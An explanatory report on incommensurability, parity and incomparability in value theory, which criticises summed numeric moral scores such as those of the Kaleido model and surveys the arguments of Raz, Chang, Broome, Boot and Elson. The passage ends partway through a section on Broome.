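# Incommensurable values, parity, and whether numeric scores can represent them

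## How a scored moral verdict is made, and what incommensurability means

In ethics and the theory of choice, two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual examples are choices between goods of very different kinds, such as a career in law and a career in music. Philosophers disagree about whether such pairs exist. The disagreement matters for any method that puts numbers on values and adds them up, because two sums are always either equal or one is higher. Cost-benefit analysis works this way, and so do some AI systems that give moral verdicts.

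A friend who has given a dull speech at a wedding asks how it went. The friend's well-being counts in favour of a lie, which would spare their feelings, and honesty counts against it. Each of these is a *consideration*, meaning a value, right or duty that counts for or against an action.

### How Kaleido scores the lie

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure of scoring such considerations with a language model and adding the scores. They illustrate their model, Kaleido, with situations such as "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings". They worried that AI systems fit average opinion and so obscure conflicts between values, and they wanted a model that would show the conflicting considerations side by side. Producing verdicts was an extension of that work, not its main purpose.

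Sorensen and colleagues began with 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model for moral judgments. One of the ten largest clusters, with 62 situations, is about lying to friends to protect their feelings or the friendship. For each situation, OpenAI's GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that might bear on it, explained each one, and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on context. This produced a dataset of 218,000 considerations. Sorensen and colleagues then trained an open language model with three billion parameters on this dataset, along with smaller and larger versions.

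Given the lie, the trained model first generates 100 candidate considerations, among them "Honesty" and "Friend's well-being". For each candidate, the model then answers yes or no to whether it is relevant to the situation, and the *relevance score* is the probability the model assigns to "yes". In the illustration, honesty is relevant to the lie and economic well-being is not. The program then discards candidates whose relevance score falls below a threshold and candidates that nearly repeat one another. Sorensen and colleagues tuned these thresholds so that the remaining lists would match GPT-4's as closely as possible. With the standard settings, about eight considerations remain per situation on average; a "concise" setting leaves five and a "verbose" one eleven.

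The third score is *valence*, meaning whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. The model again assigns a probability to each of the three answers. Honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it.

The last step turns all this into a verdict on the action *a*:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

The sum runs over every consideration *v* that passed the filter. R(v|a) is its relevance score given the action *a*, and V(v|a) is its valence given that action. A *scored verdict* is a moral judgment reached by multiplying each consideration's relevance by its valence and adding the products.

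Sorensen and colleagues give no rule for turning a valence made of three probabilities into one number. Two details of their experiments suggest that they summed the three probabilities separately. On two test sets with no neutral label they set the "either" probability to zero, and elsewhere they measure the verdict's entropy, the spread of a probability distribution, which requires more than one probability. On this reading the sum yields three totals, and the largest decides the verdict. A more compact interpretation of the formula subtracts the probability of "opposes" from the probability of "supports", which gives a valence between −1 and +1. Both versions put the same side ahead, since the signed total is the "supports" total minus the "opposes" total.

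The code repository for *Value Kaleidoscope* includes output for the action of biking to work instead of driving. Convenience has a relevance score of 0.98, with probabilities of 0.03 for "supports", 0.75 for "opposes" and 0.22 for "either". Its signed contribution is therefore 0.98 × (0.03 − 0.75), or about −0.71. The seven other considerations all lean toward support, and the total is about +4.6. Three of the seven are a duty to be environmentally responsible, the value of environmental sustainability, and a right to a clean environment. These are nearly the same concern, yet each adds about one point. The program checks for near-duplicates only within each type, so a concern that appears as a value, a right and a duty can count three times.

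The formula also does not distinguish between the types. Sorensen and colleagues describe duties as weighty reasons that competing concerns do not easily override, but a duty with a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8 contributes the same amount to the sum as a value with those scores.

### The worked sum

Here is the lie with only two considerations and with invented figures.

| Consideration | Relevance score | Valence | Product |
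|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | +0.9 | +0.72 |
| Total | | | 0 |

Now suppose the valence of the friend's well-being is 0.95 instead of 0.9. Its product rises to 0.76 and the total to +0.04, so the lie becomes acceptable if a positive total counts as "acceptable". If the relevance of honesty then rises from 0.9 to 0.95, its product becomes −0.76 and the total returns to zero.

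The relevance scores here serve as a *weighting*, one assignment of relative importance to the values at stake. Sorensen and colleagues count it as an advantage that users can change the weighting, for instance by giving zero weight to any value they do not wish to take into account. A user who gave honesty zero weight would get a total of +0.72 for the lie. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that anyone can inspect how much each consideration contributed. This is a merit of the method, because someone who doubts the +0.04 can see which scores produced it.

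Adding the products is only one way to combine them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compare two ways of combining the interests of several groups. One is a weighted sum of the benefits to each group. The other, the Nash product, raises each group's benefit to the power of the group's size and multiplies the results, which favours outcomes that leave no group far behind. In one of their scenarios, three equally large groups face different proposals for cutting the cost of a medical visit. One proposal saves the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and another saves each of them 51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Participants strongly preferred the proposals that the product favoured.

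That experiment concerns groups of people, and considerations within a single decision may behave differently. The product also requires scores of one or more, so signed valences would have to be rescaled first. Still, the same scores can yield opposite winners under two reasonable rules, and the scores don't determine which rule to use. Both rules give each option a single number and so rank the options.

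Later systems have kept the multiplication by relevance. In *ValuePilot* (2025), a framework for decisions that take account of a user's own values, each possible action has a score on each value. After the user's preferences have been factored into these scores, the system multiplies each one by the value's relevance to the scenario. A further procedure then uses the results to select an action.

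### What the zero could mean

The first version of the sum came to exactly zero, and it is not obvious what someone who has to answer the friend should conclude from that.

The lie and the truth may be exactly equally good. Then any change that makes the lie a little better, with everything else fixed, also makes it better than the truth, and the move to "acceptable" at +0.04 was correct. Or one of them may be better, but the scores are too coarse to show which. Then both the zero and the +0.04 fall within the method's error, and the +0.04 is an instance of *false precision*, meaning a number or verdict more exact than the values or evidence behind it warrant. Finally, the two options may have no ordinary ranking, so that neither is better and they are not equal. A slightly kinder lie might then still not be better than the truth. This idea underlies the *small improvement test*, the standard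 argument that such cases exist. A choice of this last kind is a *hard choice* in the strict sense, whereas a choice with a best answer that the chooser does not know is merely uncertain.

Arithmetic cannot separate these possibilities, since all three are compatible with the same total. A signed total also fails to distinguish a torn case from a trivial one. An action on which no consideration bears, such as scratching one's ear, scores zero too, as does an action whose considerations all come out as "either". Keeping three totals would help separate torn cases from trivial ones. Suppose that the probabilities for honesty were 0.05 "supports", 0.85 "opposes" and 0.10 "either", and those for the friend's well-being were 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06, which fits the valences in the table. The lie would then total 0.78 on each side, while scratching one's ear would total nearly nothing on both. But one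 would expect 0.78 against 0.78 both from exact equality and from options that have no ranking, so the extra totals do not help with that distinction.

V(a) scores a single action and compares it with the alternative only implicitly, through the convention that zero marks the boundary of the acceptable. One could score telling the truth separately. If its scores exactly mirrored those of the lie, it would total zero in the first version and −0.04 in the second. But the model assigns scores situation by situation, so they may not mirror each other. Both the lie and the truth could then come out positive, and one would have to compare the two totals to say which is better.

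### Values, options and scales

Honesty is an abstract value. Telling this friend the truth about this speech is a concrete option that displays honesty to some degree, along with frankness, unkindness and other qualities. Philosophers call options and other concrete things that have value *bearers* of value. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that general truths about abstract values rest on many particular comparisons between their instances. She suggests that happiness may matter more to a good life than the pleasure of food, while the best meal of someone's life may still contribute more to that life than a passing moment of cheerfulness. So even a correct general ranking of honesty above kindness would leave open what to say about the speech.

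Kaleido's scores depend on the situation, which is a point in the method's favour. Sorensen and colleagues ran the model on a woman kissing a man, kissing him when he does not agree, and kissing him when he is sick. In the model's output, consent could count for or against the first kiss and counted against the second. Health, usually irrelevant to a kiss, counted against the third.

A *cardinal* scale shows how much better one thing is than another, while an *ordinal* scale shows only their order. Finishing times in a race are cardinal. Finishing places are ordinal, because they don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. The word "incommensurable" comes from a Greek term for the lack of a common measure. Aristotle used it for the Pythagorean discovery that the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure in whole numbers or their ratios. Modern mathematics has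 real numbers that cover both lengths, so that example no longer works, but the idea of two things without a common cardinal unit has survived.

If two values lack such a unit, Chang argues, no one can model them on the real numbers as physicists model mass and length, and expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis are at best crude heuristics for choosing between options that involve them. She thinks the damage is limited because no plausible ethical theory depends on a common unit of value. But a scored verdict does depend on one, since the −0.72 for honesty cancels the +0.72 for the friend's well-being only if a point of the first is worth a point of the second. A defender of the method might reply that the scores measure support for the action, which is a single quantity, rather than amounts of honesty or well-being. That reply is coherent, but it assumes the point in dispute,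 that support from honesty and support from kindness come in the same unit.

Options can be ranked even when their values have no common unit. Chang's example uses justice and mercy, which plausibly have none. A state's policy of punishing crimes in proportion to their gravity clearly does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write someone a parking ticket. We can see this without knowing how many units of mercy make a unit of justice. The friend's case has easy versions too. If the lie concealed a medical result that the friend had to act on, and spared them only an afternoon's worry, it would be worse than the truth, regardless of how honesty trades off against kindness.

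If two options are incomparable, meaning that no value relation holds between them, they are also incommensurable, because measuring them in a common unit would rank them.

### Incommensurable, incomparable, on a par

Writers use "incommensurable" in several ways. For Chang it means the lack of a common cardinal unit, and she applies it chiefly to abstract values. The philosopher Joseph Raz treats it as a synonym of "incomparable". James Griffin, another philosopher, includes cases where even the smallest amount of one value outranks any amount of another, although each value could still be measured precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves the word for pairs of value bearers where neither is better and the two are not equally good. From here on, this report uses that last sense and applies it to options. It calls values that merely have no shared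 measure "values without a common unit".

Every comparison also holds in some respect. Chang notes that although chalk and cheese differ greatly, cheese tastes better. The lie is better than the truth for the friend's mood at the wedding and worse in terms of honesty, and both comparisons are easy. Only the comparison in the respect that matters for the choice is hard, here something like overall moral acceptability. Chang calls this respect the "covering consideration". A comparison without one is incomplete, and a comparison in a respect that does not apply to the things compared makes no sense. The number four, for example, is neither tastier nor less tasty than beauty. Philosophers set such cases aside as "noncomparable" because no real choice depends on them.

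Two options are *incomparable* in a given respect when no positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", specifies how two things compare. "Not better than" is not positive, because it only rules out one way they might compare. Most philosophers have assumed *trichotomy*, the thesis that the only positive relations are better, worse and equally good. If trichotomy is true, two options are incommensurable exactly when they are incomparable.

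Chang denies that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two options can compare. She holds that some options stand in a fourth relation, being *on a par*, which means they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. To show that the question is open, she imagines a person who recognizes only "better" and "worse". Offered two identical bowls of ice cream, this person finds that neither tastes better and concludes that they cannot be compared. Everyone else sees that the person has missed equality, and could argue the point without changing what "comparable" means. So the meaning of "comparable" does not by itself settle how many relations there are, and defining incomparability as the absence of better, worse and equal assumes a disputed claim. The argument leaves room for a fourth relation but does not show that any options stand in it.

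The last term, *completeness*, comes from decision theory. It is the axiom that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other, meaning better or equally good. Completeness is easy to confuse with trichotomy, but a philosopher can accept trichotomy and reject completeness by holding that better, worse and equally good are the only ways two options can compare, and that some pairs compare in none of these ways. Parity is incompatible with both completeness and trichotomy.

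| How two options relate | Incommensurable? | Incomparable? | Possible under trichotomy? | Possible under completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| On a par | Yes | No | No | No |
| No positive relation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A scored verdict can represent only the first two rows, whether one compares the total for the lie with zero or with the total for the truth.

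Philosophers offer four main accounts of cases like the friend's, where neither option seems better and they do not seem equal. On the first, the lie is better than, worse than or equal to the truth, but people don't know which. According to John Broome and others, "better than" is vague, like "bald", so it can be indeterminate which of these three relations holds. Chang argues that at least some such pairs are on a par, meaning that they can be compared even though neither option is better and they are not equal. Raz holds that the options are incomparable.

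## The case that some options are on a par or cannot be compared

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Isaiah Berlin suggested that the conflict between different kinds of liberty might be a clash between absolute values that are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the use of the term in ethics and political philosophy to this lecture. They also list some later interpretations of the claim. The mildest of Bernard Williams's readings is that there is no single currency in which people can compare all values. The strongest is that no conflict between values has a rational solution.

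To show that some options have no ordinary ranking, one has to look at how particular options compare. Options can sometimes be ranked even when their values have no common unit, as the example of justice and mercy showed. A sense of loss is also weak evidence, because people can feel it even when the choice is easy. James Griffin pointed out that what people gain from one option often can't replace what they give up in the other. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may feel a loss on choosing two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate, because no amount of vanilla replaces the chocolate.

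### Raz's lawyer and clarinettist

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options cannot be compared. He imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and Raz thought it need not be.

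Raz turned this into a test. Two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better and there is, or could be, another option that is better than one but not better than the other. For Raz, options that pass the test are incomparable.

Raz also had a separate argument about money and companionship. Suppose a stranger offers someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz explains the indignation partly by the symbolic significance of refusing to compare companionship with money. He claims that people must regard the two as incommensurable in order to have certain relationships at all. He does not think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave up company for money would act against reason, and he does not believe that they do. Ruth Chang objects that this argument makes incommensurability depend on which social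 conventions a person takes part in.

Elizabeth Anderson took the related position that when comparing two goods serves no practical purpose, claims about which is better are neither true nor false. She argued that someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily think about what they owe to their mother and their friend, and would not ask which is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare such goods. The example of the two careers avoids these disputes, because nobody finds it improper to compare careers and the comparison has an obvious purpose.

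### The small improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls Raz's form of reasoning the small improvement argument and regards it as the strongest existing argument for incomparability. Her version compares a legal career with a philosophical one in respect of goodness as a career:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
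3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.
4. Therefore neither of the original careers is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

Premise 1 rules out "better" and "worse". Premises 2 and 3 rule out "equally good" when combined with the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. Suppose the original careers were equally good. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career, so by the principle it would also be better than the philosophical career, which premise 3 denies.

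The step is a form of transitivity. If A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good, then A+ is better than B. The argument relies on this, but it also implies that "not worse than" is not transitive, even though "better than" is. The original legal career is not worse than the philosophical one, and the philosophical one is not worse than the improved legal career, yet the original legal career is worse than the improved one.

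In the wedding speech example, if a slightly kinder lie is still not better than the truth, the original lie and the truth were not equally good.

The improvement must be in the respect that matters for the comparison. Some versions of the argument add a dollar or a beach holiday to an option even though money or holidays may not bear on the choice. Two philosophers objected to Chang that an extra $1,000 might make the legal career better only as a *legal* career. Chang replies that the argument also works within law. It may be that neither a public interest lawyer's career nor a corporate lawyer's is the better legal career, and adding $1,000 to the public interest lawyer's salary need not change that.

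Decision theorists had used similar reasoning about what people prefer before Raz applied it to what they can reasonably judge to be better. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used a small bonus to test whether a person is indifferent between two options or prefers one, though he was not trying to show that some options are incomparable. In 1958 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa came closer to the present argument in 1974. He described a person who prefers neither of two options and still prefers neither after one of them is improved, which means that the person was not indifferent.

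### Could it be ignorance?

A simple objection to Premise 1 is that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and people cannot tell which. Then an extra $1,000 might well make the improved career the better one without anyone noticing.

Chang responds with cases where the person judging is in a position to know. Suppose someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to them than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. A sceptic would have to say that one of the drinks does taste better to this person, or that they taste exactly equally good, and that the person can't find out which is true. Jeff McMahan raised the problem that the memory of the coffee may fade before the drinker gets to the tea. Chang suggests using two dresses instead, which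 a person can see side by side.

A sceptic could accept the argument for tastes and deny it for careers or moral choices, where nobody has this kind of authority. So Chang describes a committee that has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her published work. The members read everything, take advice from around the world and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang takes this as positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. She adds that if people regularly make such judgments and are regularly wrong, the sceptic has to explain why. This case is less convincing than the coffee and tea, because a careful committee might reach the same conclusion about two candidates who differed by too little to detect.

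Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, adds that the sceptic sets the standard of certainty too high. To make a decision, people need what she calls practical certainty, and how sure they must be depends on the stakes. Someone on the way to work who is fairly sure of having switched off the kitchen lights can reasonably keep going, but someone wondering whether they left an infant in a closed car needs to be much surer. She thinks people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. She grants that people who face hard choices are usually ignorant of many things, but argues that their ignorance need not be what makes the choices hard.

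She also has a version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. It starts from the idea that for some very different options, such as a legal and a philosophical career, a single dollar cannot change one from worse than the other to better. With enough dollars added, the legal career becomes better than the philosophical one, and with enough taken away, it becomes worse. Since no single dollar can take it from worse to better, at some salary in between it is neither. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the starting idea, so the careers cannot be equally good at that salary.

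Because this version proceeds dollar by dollar, it resembles the ancient *sorites* paradox, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, so by repeating this step one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Chang's premise is weaker than the paradox's, since she accepts that enough dollars do make the legal career better. But a critic can still say that the middle cases are merely vague, a rival explanation that many philosophers prefer.

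### From Michelangelo to Talentlessi

If the small improvement argument works, some pairs of options do not stand in any of the three familiar relations. Raz concludes that these options are incomparable. Chang points out that his conclusion depends on trichotomy, which she rejects. She offers a second argument, the chaining argument, to show that at least some of the pairs are comparable.

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, where each is just like the one before but slightly worse in one respect of creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable.

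Chang's principle is that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in one respect cannot make them incomparable. If Mozart is comparable with the sculptor Talentlessi, he is also comparable with a sculptor who is very slightly better than Talentlessi in one respect. Repeating this step eventually leads to Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

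Chang's argument needs only the claim that each small change to the sculptor leaves him comparable with Mozart. It does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, it would not need the sculptors in between, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo.

She bases her defence of the principle on her account of comparability. When two things are comparable, there is some evaluative difference between them, which is zero if they are equally good. When they are incomparable, there is no evaluative difference at all, not even a zero one. She finds it hard to believe that a slight change in one respect could remove an evaluative difference altogether.

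Chang acknowledges that the principle has exceptions. Many economists of the 1930s and later held that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. On this view, one state of affairs is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Any other two states are incomparable, unless everyone is equally well off in both. For example, if two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in another, the states are incomparable. But if the first person's level in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first. A one-point change in one respect has made the states comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where people can balance the relevant respects against each other.

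A change in one respect can also bring in a new value. A lawyer whose salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600 ends up among the rich, and that status may itself affect how good the career is. Comparability might then fail to carry over from one end of the series to the other. Chang replies that she needs only one series where this does not happen, and she thinks the series of sculptors is one.

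### Does the chain hold?

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, accepts the small improvement argument but rejects the chaining argument. He scores careers on salary and working environment. Career A gets 10 for salary and 5 for environment, career B gets 5 and 10, and career C gets 1 and 5. C is worse than B on both, so the two are easy to compare.

Suppose C's salary rises one point at a time until C becomes career A. Up to a salary of 5, C is no better than B in any respect, so nobody has to weigh salary against environment. Above 5, C pays better than B but has a worse environment, so salary and environment must be weighed against each other. Raz and Chang disagree about whether that is possible. The easy comparison at low salaries is therefore poor evidence that C and B can be compared at higher ones. Boot suspects that the argument about the sculptors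 has the same flaw, because Talentlessi seems worse than Mozart in every respect of creativity.

Chang's restriction to cases where people can balance the respects would deal with this. The series would then have to start from a career that is better than B in one respect but still clearly worse overall. Boot considers a career with 6 for salary and 5 for environment. Calling it worse than B assumes that five points of environment outweigh one point of salary, which a believer in incomparability need not accept. If the salaries differ by only a few cents, B is clearly better, but only because people can ignore a few cents, which does not show how to weigh a large difference in salary.

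In his last objection, Boot grants Chang a starting career that is clearly worse than B despite a real advantage in salary. Reason then settles the choice between that career and B, but not the choice between A and B. Somewhere along the series, the choice changes from settled to open, and several philosophers treat this change as the sign of incomparability. The objection is weaker than Boot's point about weighing, since Chang does not accept that options must be incomparable when reason leaves the choice between them open. Boot claims only to have undermined the argument for comparability, not to have shown that A and B are incomparable.

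Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the chaining argument, with its series of sculptors, to the fallacy of the heap. In one version of that fallacy, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich who wasn't already, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. The fallacy depends on the vagueness of "rich", and Elson suspects that the chaining argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with Mozart". This objection needs no claims about salaries or working environments.

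Chang saw this danger and gave several replies. Some valid arguments have the same form, such as the proof that every number reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 1 is a natural number. "Comparable" also seems different from "rich", because people can be more or less rich, whereas two things are either comparable or not. Chang admits that this may not be decisive, and there is some reason for doubt, since "heap" is the standard example of a vague word even though people don't say that one pile of sand is more of a heap than another.

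Her main reply is that hard cases differ from borderline cases. Suppose Herbert is a borderline case of "bald", and Jack has to sort him as "bald" or "not bald". If the result doesn't matter, Jack may as well flip a coin, and if Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack has to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, a coin flip would be inappropriate, and if Jill decides differently, they have something to argue about. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative".

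Elson accepts that conclusion for the sake of argument. Even if Raz is right that Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, there could still be vagueness further down the series, between the sculptors who are definitely worse than Mozart and those who are definitely incomparable with him. Similarly, "rich" has a vague boundary even though millionaires are definitely rich. Chang's test with Jack and Jill concerns Michelangelo, at the top of the series, so it doesn't rule out vagueness lower down, which would be enough to make the chaining argument fallacious.

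If "comparable with Mozart" has a vague boundary, that would also explain why Chang's principle seems so plausible. People would find it hard to believe that a slight improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, just as they find it hard to believe that a single pound could make someone rich.

Chang could insist that the boundary between comparable and incomparable sculptors would have to be sharp. Then, if Raz is right, there is an exact number of improvements after which a sculptor stops being comparable with Mozart. Her principle simply rules this out, so someone who believes in a sharp boundary has no reason to accept the principle, and the series of sculptors gives it no further support. Elson does not claim to have refuted parity or to have proved that the chaining argument is a case of the heap paradox. Proving the latter would require knowing independently that Mozart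 and Michelangelo are incomparable.

Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also challenges Chang's argument that the items are comparable. He concludes that if his worries are justified, her argument for a fourth form of comparability fails. Boot's and Elson's objections cast doubt on the step from "none of the three relations holds" to "the two are nevertheless comparable", not on the small improvement argument. Without that step, Chang has a fourth relation that *could* hold between Mozart and Michelangelo, but Raz can still say that none of the four does.

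### What kind of relation parity would be

Erik Carlson considered Chang's argument against trichotomy careful but complained that her description of parity was "sketchy", and *Parity Defined in Terms of ...* is his attempt to do better. Chang gives a fuller account in *Hard Choices*, where she describes the evaluative difference between two things by asking whether it favours one of them, which she calls bias, and whether its size is zero.

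| Relation between A and B | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is its size more than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Chang thinks two things are on a par if they are very different in quality but "in the same neighborhood" of value overall. Her example is a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. The sorbet is tart and refreshing, the pie is sweet and comforting, and neither tastes better. Yet the difference between them is greater than the difference between the sorbet and itself, which is zero. A thimbleful of sorbet is not in the same neighborhood as a generous slice of pie, so the pie is better.

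People are used to sizes of difference from lengths and weights, where any difference above zero has a direction, because one thing is longer or heavier than the other. Chang answers that values, unlike weights, have qualities as well as quantities, and that nothing guarantees the two have the same structure. A difference in value could then have a size but no direction. A critic may still wonder whether positing such a difference just restates the finding that neither dessert is better and that they are not equally good.

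Parity is symmetric, as equality is, so the sorbet is on a par with the pie and the pie with the sorbet. But unlike equality, parity never holds between a thing and itself, and it is not transitive. Pie with whipped cream can be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, even though pie with whipped cream is better than plain pie.

Derek Parfit and James Griffin had already suggested that some things are only "roughly equal". In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The Novelist is neither better nor worse than the First Poet, and the Second Poet has a slight edge over the First. It doesn't follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Two things can be roughly equal even when the difference between them is large or the choice between them is important. Parfit later spoke of imprecise equality, and insisted that the imprecision is not vagueness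 or ignorance but "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

Parfit's rough equality and Chang's parity fit the same pattern of judgments, and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who has his own account of value relations, gives both the same definition. The disagreement is over what explains the pattern. As Chang reads Parfit, "better", "worse" and "equally good" each have a precise and a rough version, and any two comparable things stand in one of the three relations in one version or the other, so trichotomy holds in a looser form. For Chang, parity is a further relation, not an imprecise form of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to her a stronger interpretation, on which calling two things roughly equal means that one is better but nobody can say by how much. It adds that Parfit's remarks are too elusive to settle how the two notions differ.

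Carlson hoped to remove the mystery of parity by defining it in terms of "better", "worse" and "equally good". None of these relations holds between two things that are on a par, so the definition has to refer to how each compares with other things, much as one can define "cousin" by way of parents and siblings. The small improvement argument already uses a third item, the improved legal career, which is better than one original career but not better than the other. Raz's incomparable options share that pattern, so the definition also needs some feature of the comparisons with other items that separates parity from incomparability. If Carlson's definition succeeds, one can accept that some options are on a par and keep trichotomy, because parity would be built out of the three standard relations. Chang could then no longer claim that parity is a basic relation of its own.

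### Why hard choices are hard

Having argued for parity, Chang asks what makes a choice hard. For the reasons already given, she rejects the answer that hard choices come from ignorance. She also rejects the answer that the values at stake have no common unit, because a choice between such values can be easy, as with justice and mercy. Similarly, someone may be sure that pie tastes better with whipped cream than without it, even though there is no obvious unit for measuring the pleasure of each.

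Chang's case against incomparability is more contentious. She assumes that people can make hard choices, such as those between careers or places to live, rationally. Sometimes a person facing such a choice concludes that they have most reason to take one option. Raz had tried to explain how this is possible when the options are incomparable. Suppose that a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts and that someone wants the pear. For Raz, this desire is not one of the reasons that went into the comparison, but it can still make choosing the pear rational. Chang objects that if the desire is relevant to which dessert to choose, it should have counted from the start, and adding it afterwards counts it twice. If it is not relevant, adding it replaces the original question with a new one.

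She also matches each relation with a response. When one option is better, a rational person chooses it. When two options are equally good, a rational person may pick either, for instance by flipping a coin. When they are incomparable, reasons give no guidance, and the person can only "plump" for one. Chang thinks plumping fits Jean-Paul Sartre's description of a young man who must decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. In Sartre's view, no values exist before the choice to guide him. She does not think plumping fits ordinary choices between careers, which people make as rational agents.

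Raz would reject this pairing. He holds that reason can rule out bad options and leave several eligible ones, and that a person who then follows their will has still chosen rationally. Similarly, Amartya Sen's account of justified choice requires only that the chosen option be no worse than the others. Chang replies that "no worse" can mean two things. It can describe how the options compare, or merely reflect that no comparison holds, and she thinks only the first can justify a choice.

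Boot argues that even if parity exists, it gives no more guidance than Raz's incomparability. In both cases, a person may rationally choose either option because neither is worse, and need not choose a particular one because neither is better. The choice still matters because the options are not equally good. Chang (2005), in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible" and claims that, once they are separated, parity plays a role in practical reasoning that incomparability cannot. In *Hard Choices*, that role depends on her view that people whose options are on a par can give themselves new reasons by committing to one of them. Boot sees the same appeal to the will in Raz, and attributes the arbitrariness of the final choice to the failure of all three ordinary relations (better, worse and equally good), whether one calls the result parity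 or incomparability.

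## The case that more than one weighting is acceptable

Raz and Chang both hold that in the hardest cases neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Other philosophers start from the weights people give to values. In the wedding speech example, the lie beats the truth if honesty's weight is slightly below the invented 0.9, and loses if it is slightly above. Perhaps none of these weightings is the only correct one. On one account, the word "better" is vague, and its meaning does not fix how much honesty counts. On another, there are several sound ways of valuing honesty and kindness, and a person may adopt any of them.

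### "Better" as a vague word

If a person is a borderline case of "bald", it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. James Griffin, John Broome, Henrik Andersson and Luke Elson, among others, think that "better than" has borderline cases too. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (2009, first published 1997), Broome asked whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. He thinks there is no determinate answer, because several factors make a building impressive and it is indeterminate exactly how they weigh against each other.

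Broome reasons about vague words with *supervaluation*, which Kit Fine set out in 1975. A vague word has many *sharpenings*, the exact meanings a speaker could give it without misusing it. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. On each sharpening of "better", the lie is better than the truth, worse, or equally good. So it is definitely true that one of these three relations holds, even if it is indeterminate which. Trichotomy and completeness therefore still hold, and the lie and the truth are not incommensurable in the strict sense.

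The vagueness view diagnoses the small improvement argument differently. A legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career on every sharpening, but on a sharpening that gives money little weight, the philosophical career may still be better than both. The improved legal career is then not definitely better than the philosophical one, which matches people's judgments. But the argument also needs the premise that neither of the original careers is better than the other, and on this view that premise is neither true nor false.

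Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that the vagueness view can explain most of the puzzling features of hard choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andersson and Elson also argue from economy. Everyone already has to accept that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains hard choices, nobody needs a fourth relation or a failure of comparison. This puts the burden of proof on Chang and Raz, but they may still be able to meet it. Broome tried to prove the stronger claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurable options.

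### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome compares Stonehenge with a series of churches that gradually become more impressive. Piggins and Salles (2007) describe a "worse zone" at one end of the series, where the churches are less impressive than Stonehenge, and a "better zone" at the other. Broome asked what lies between the two zones.

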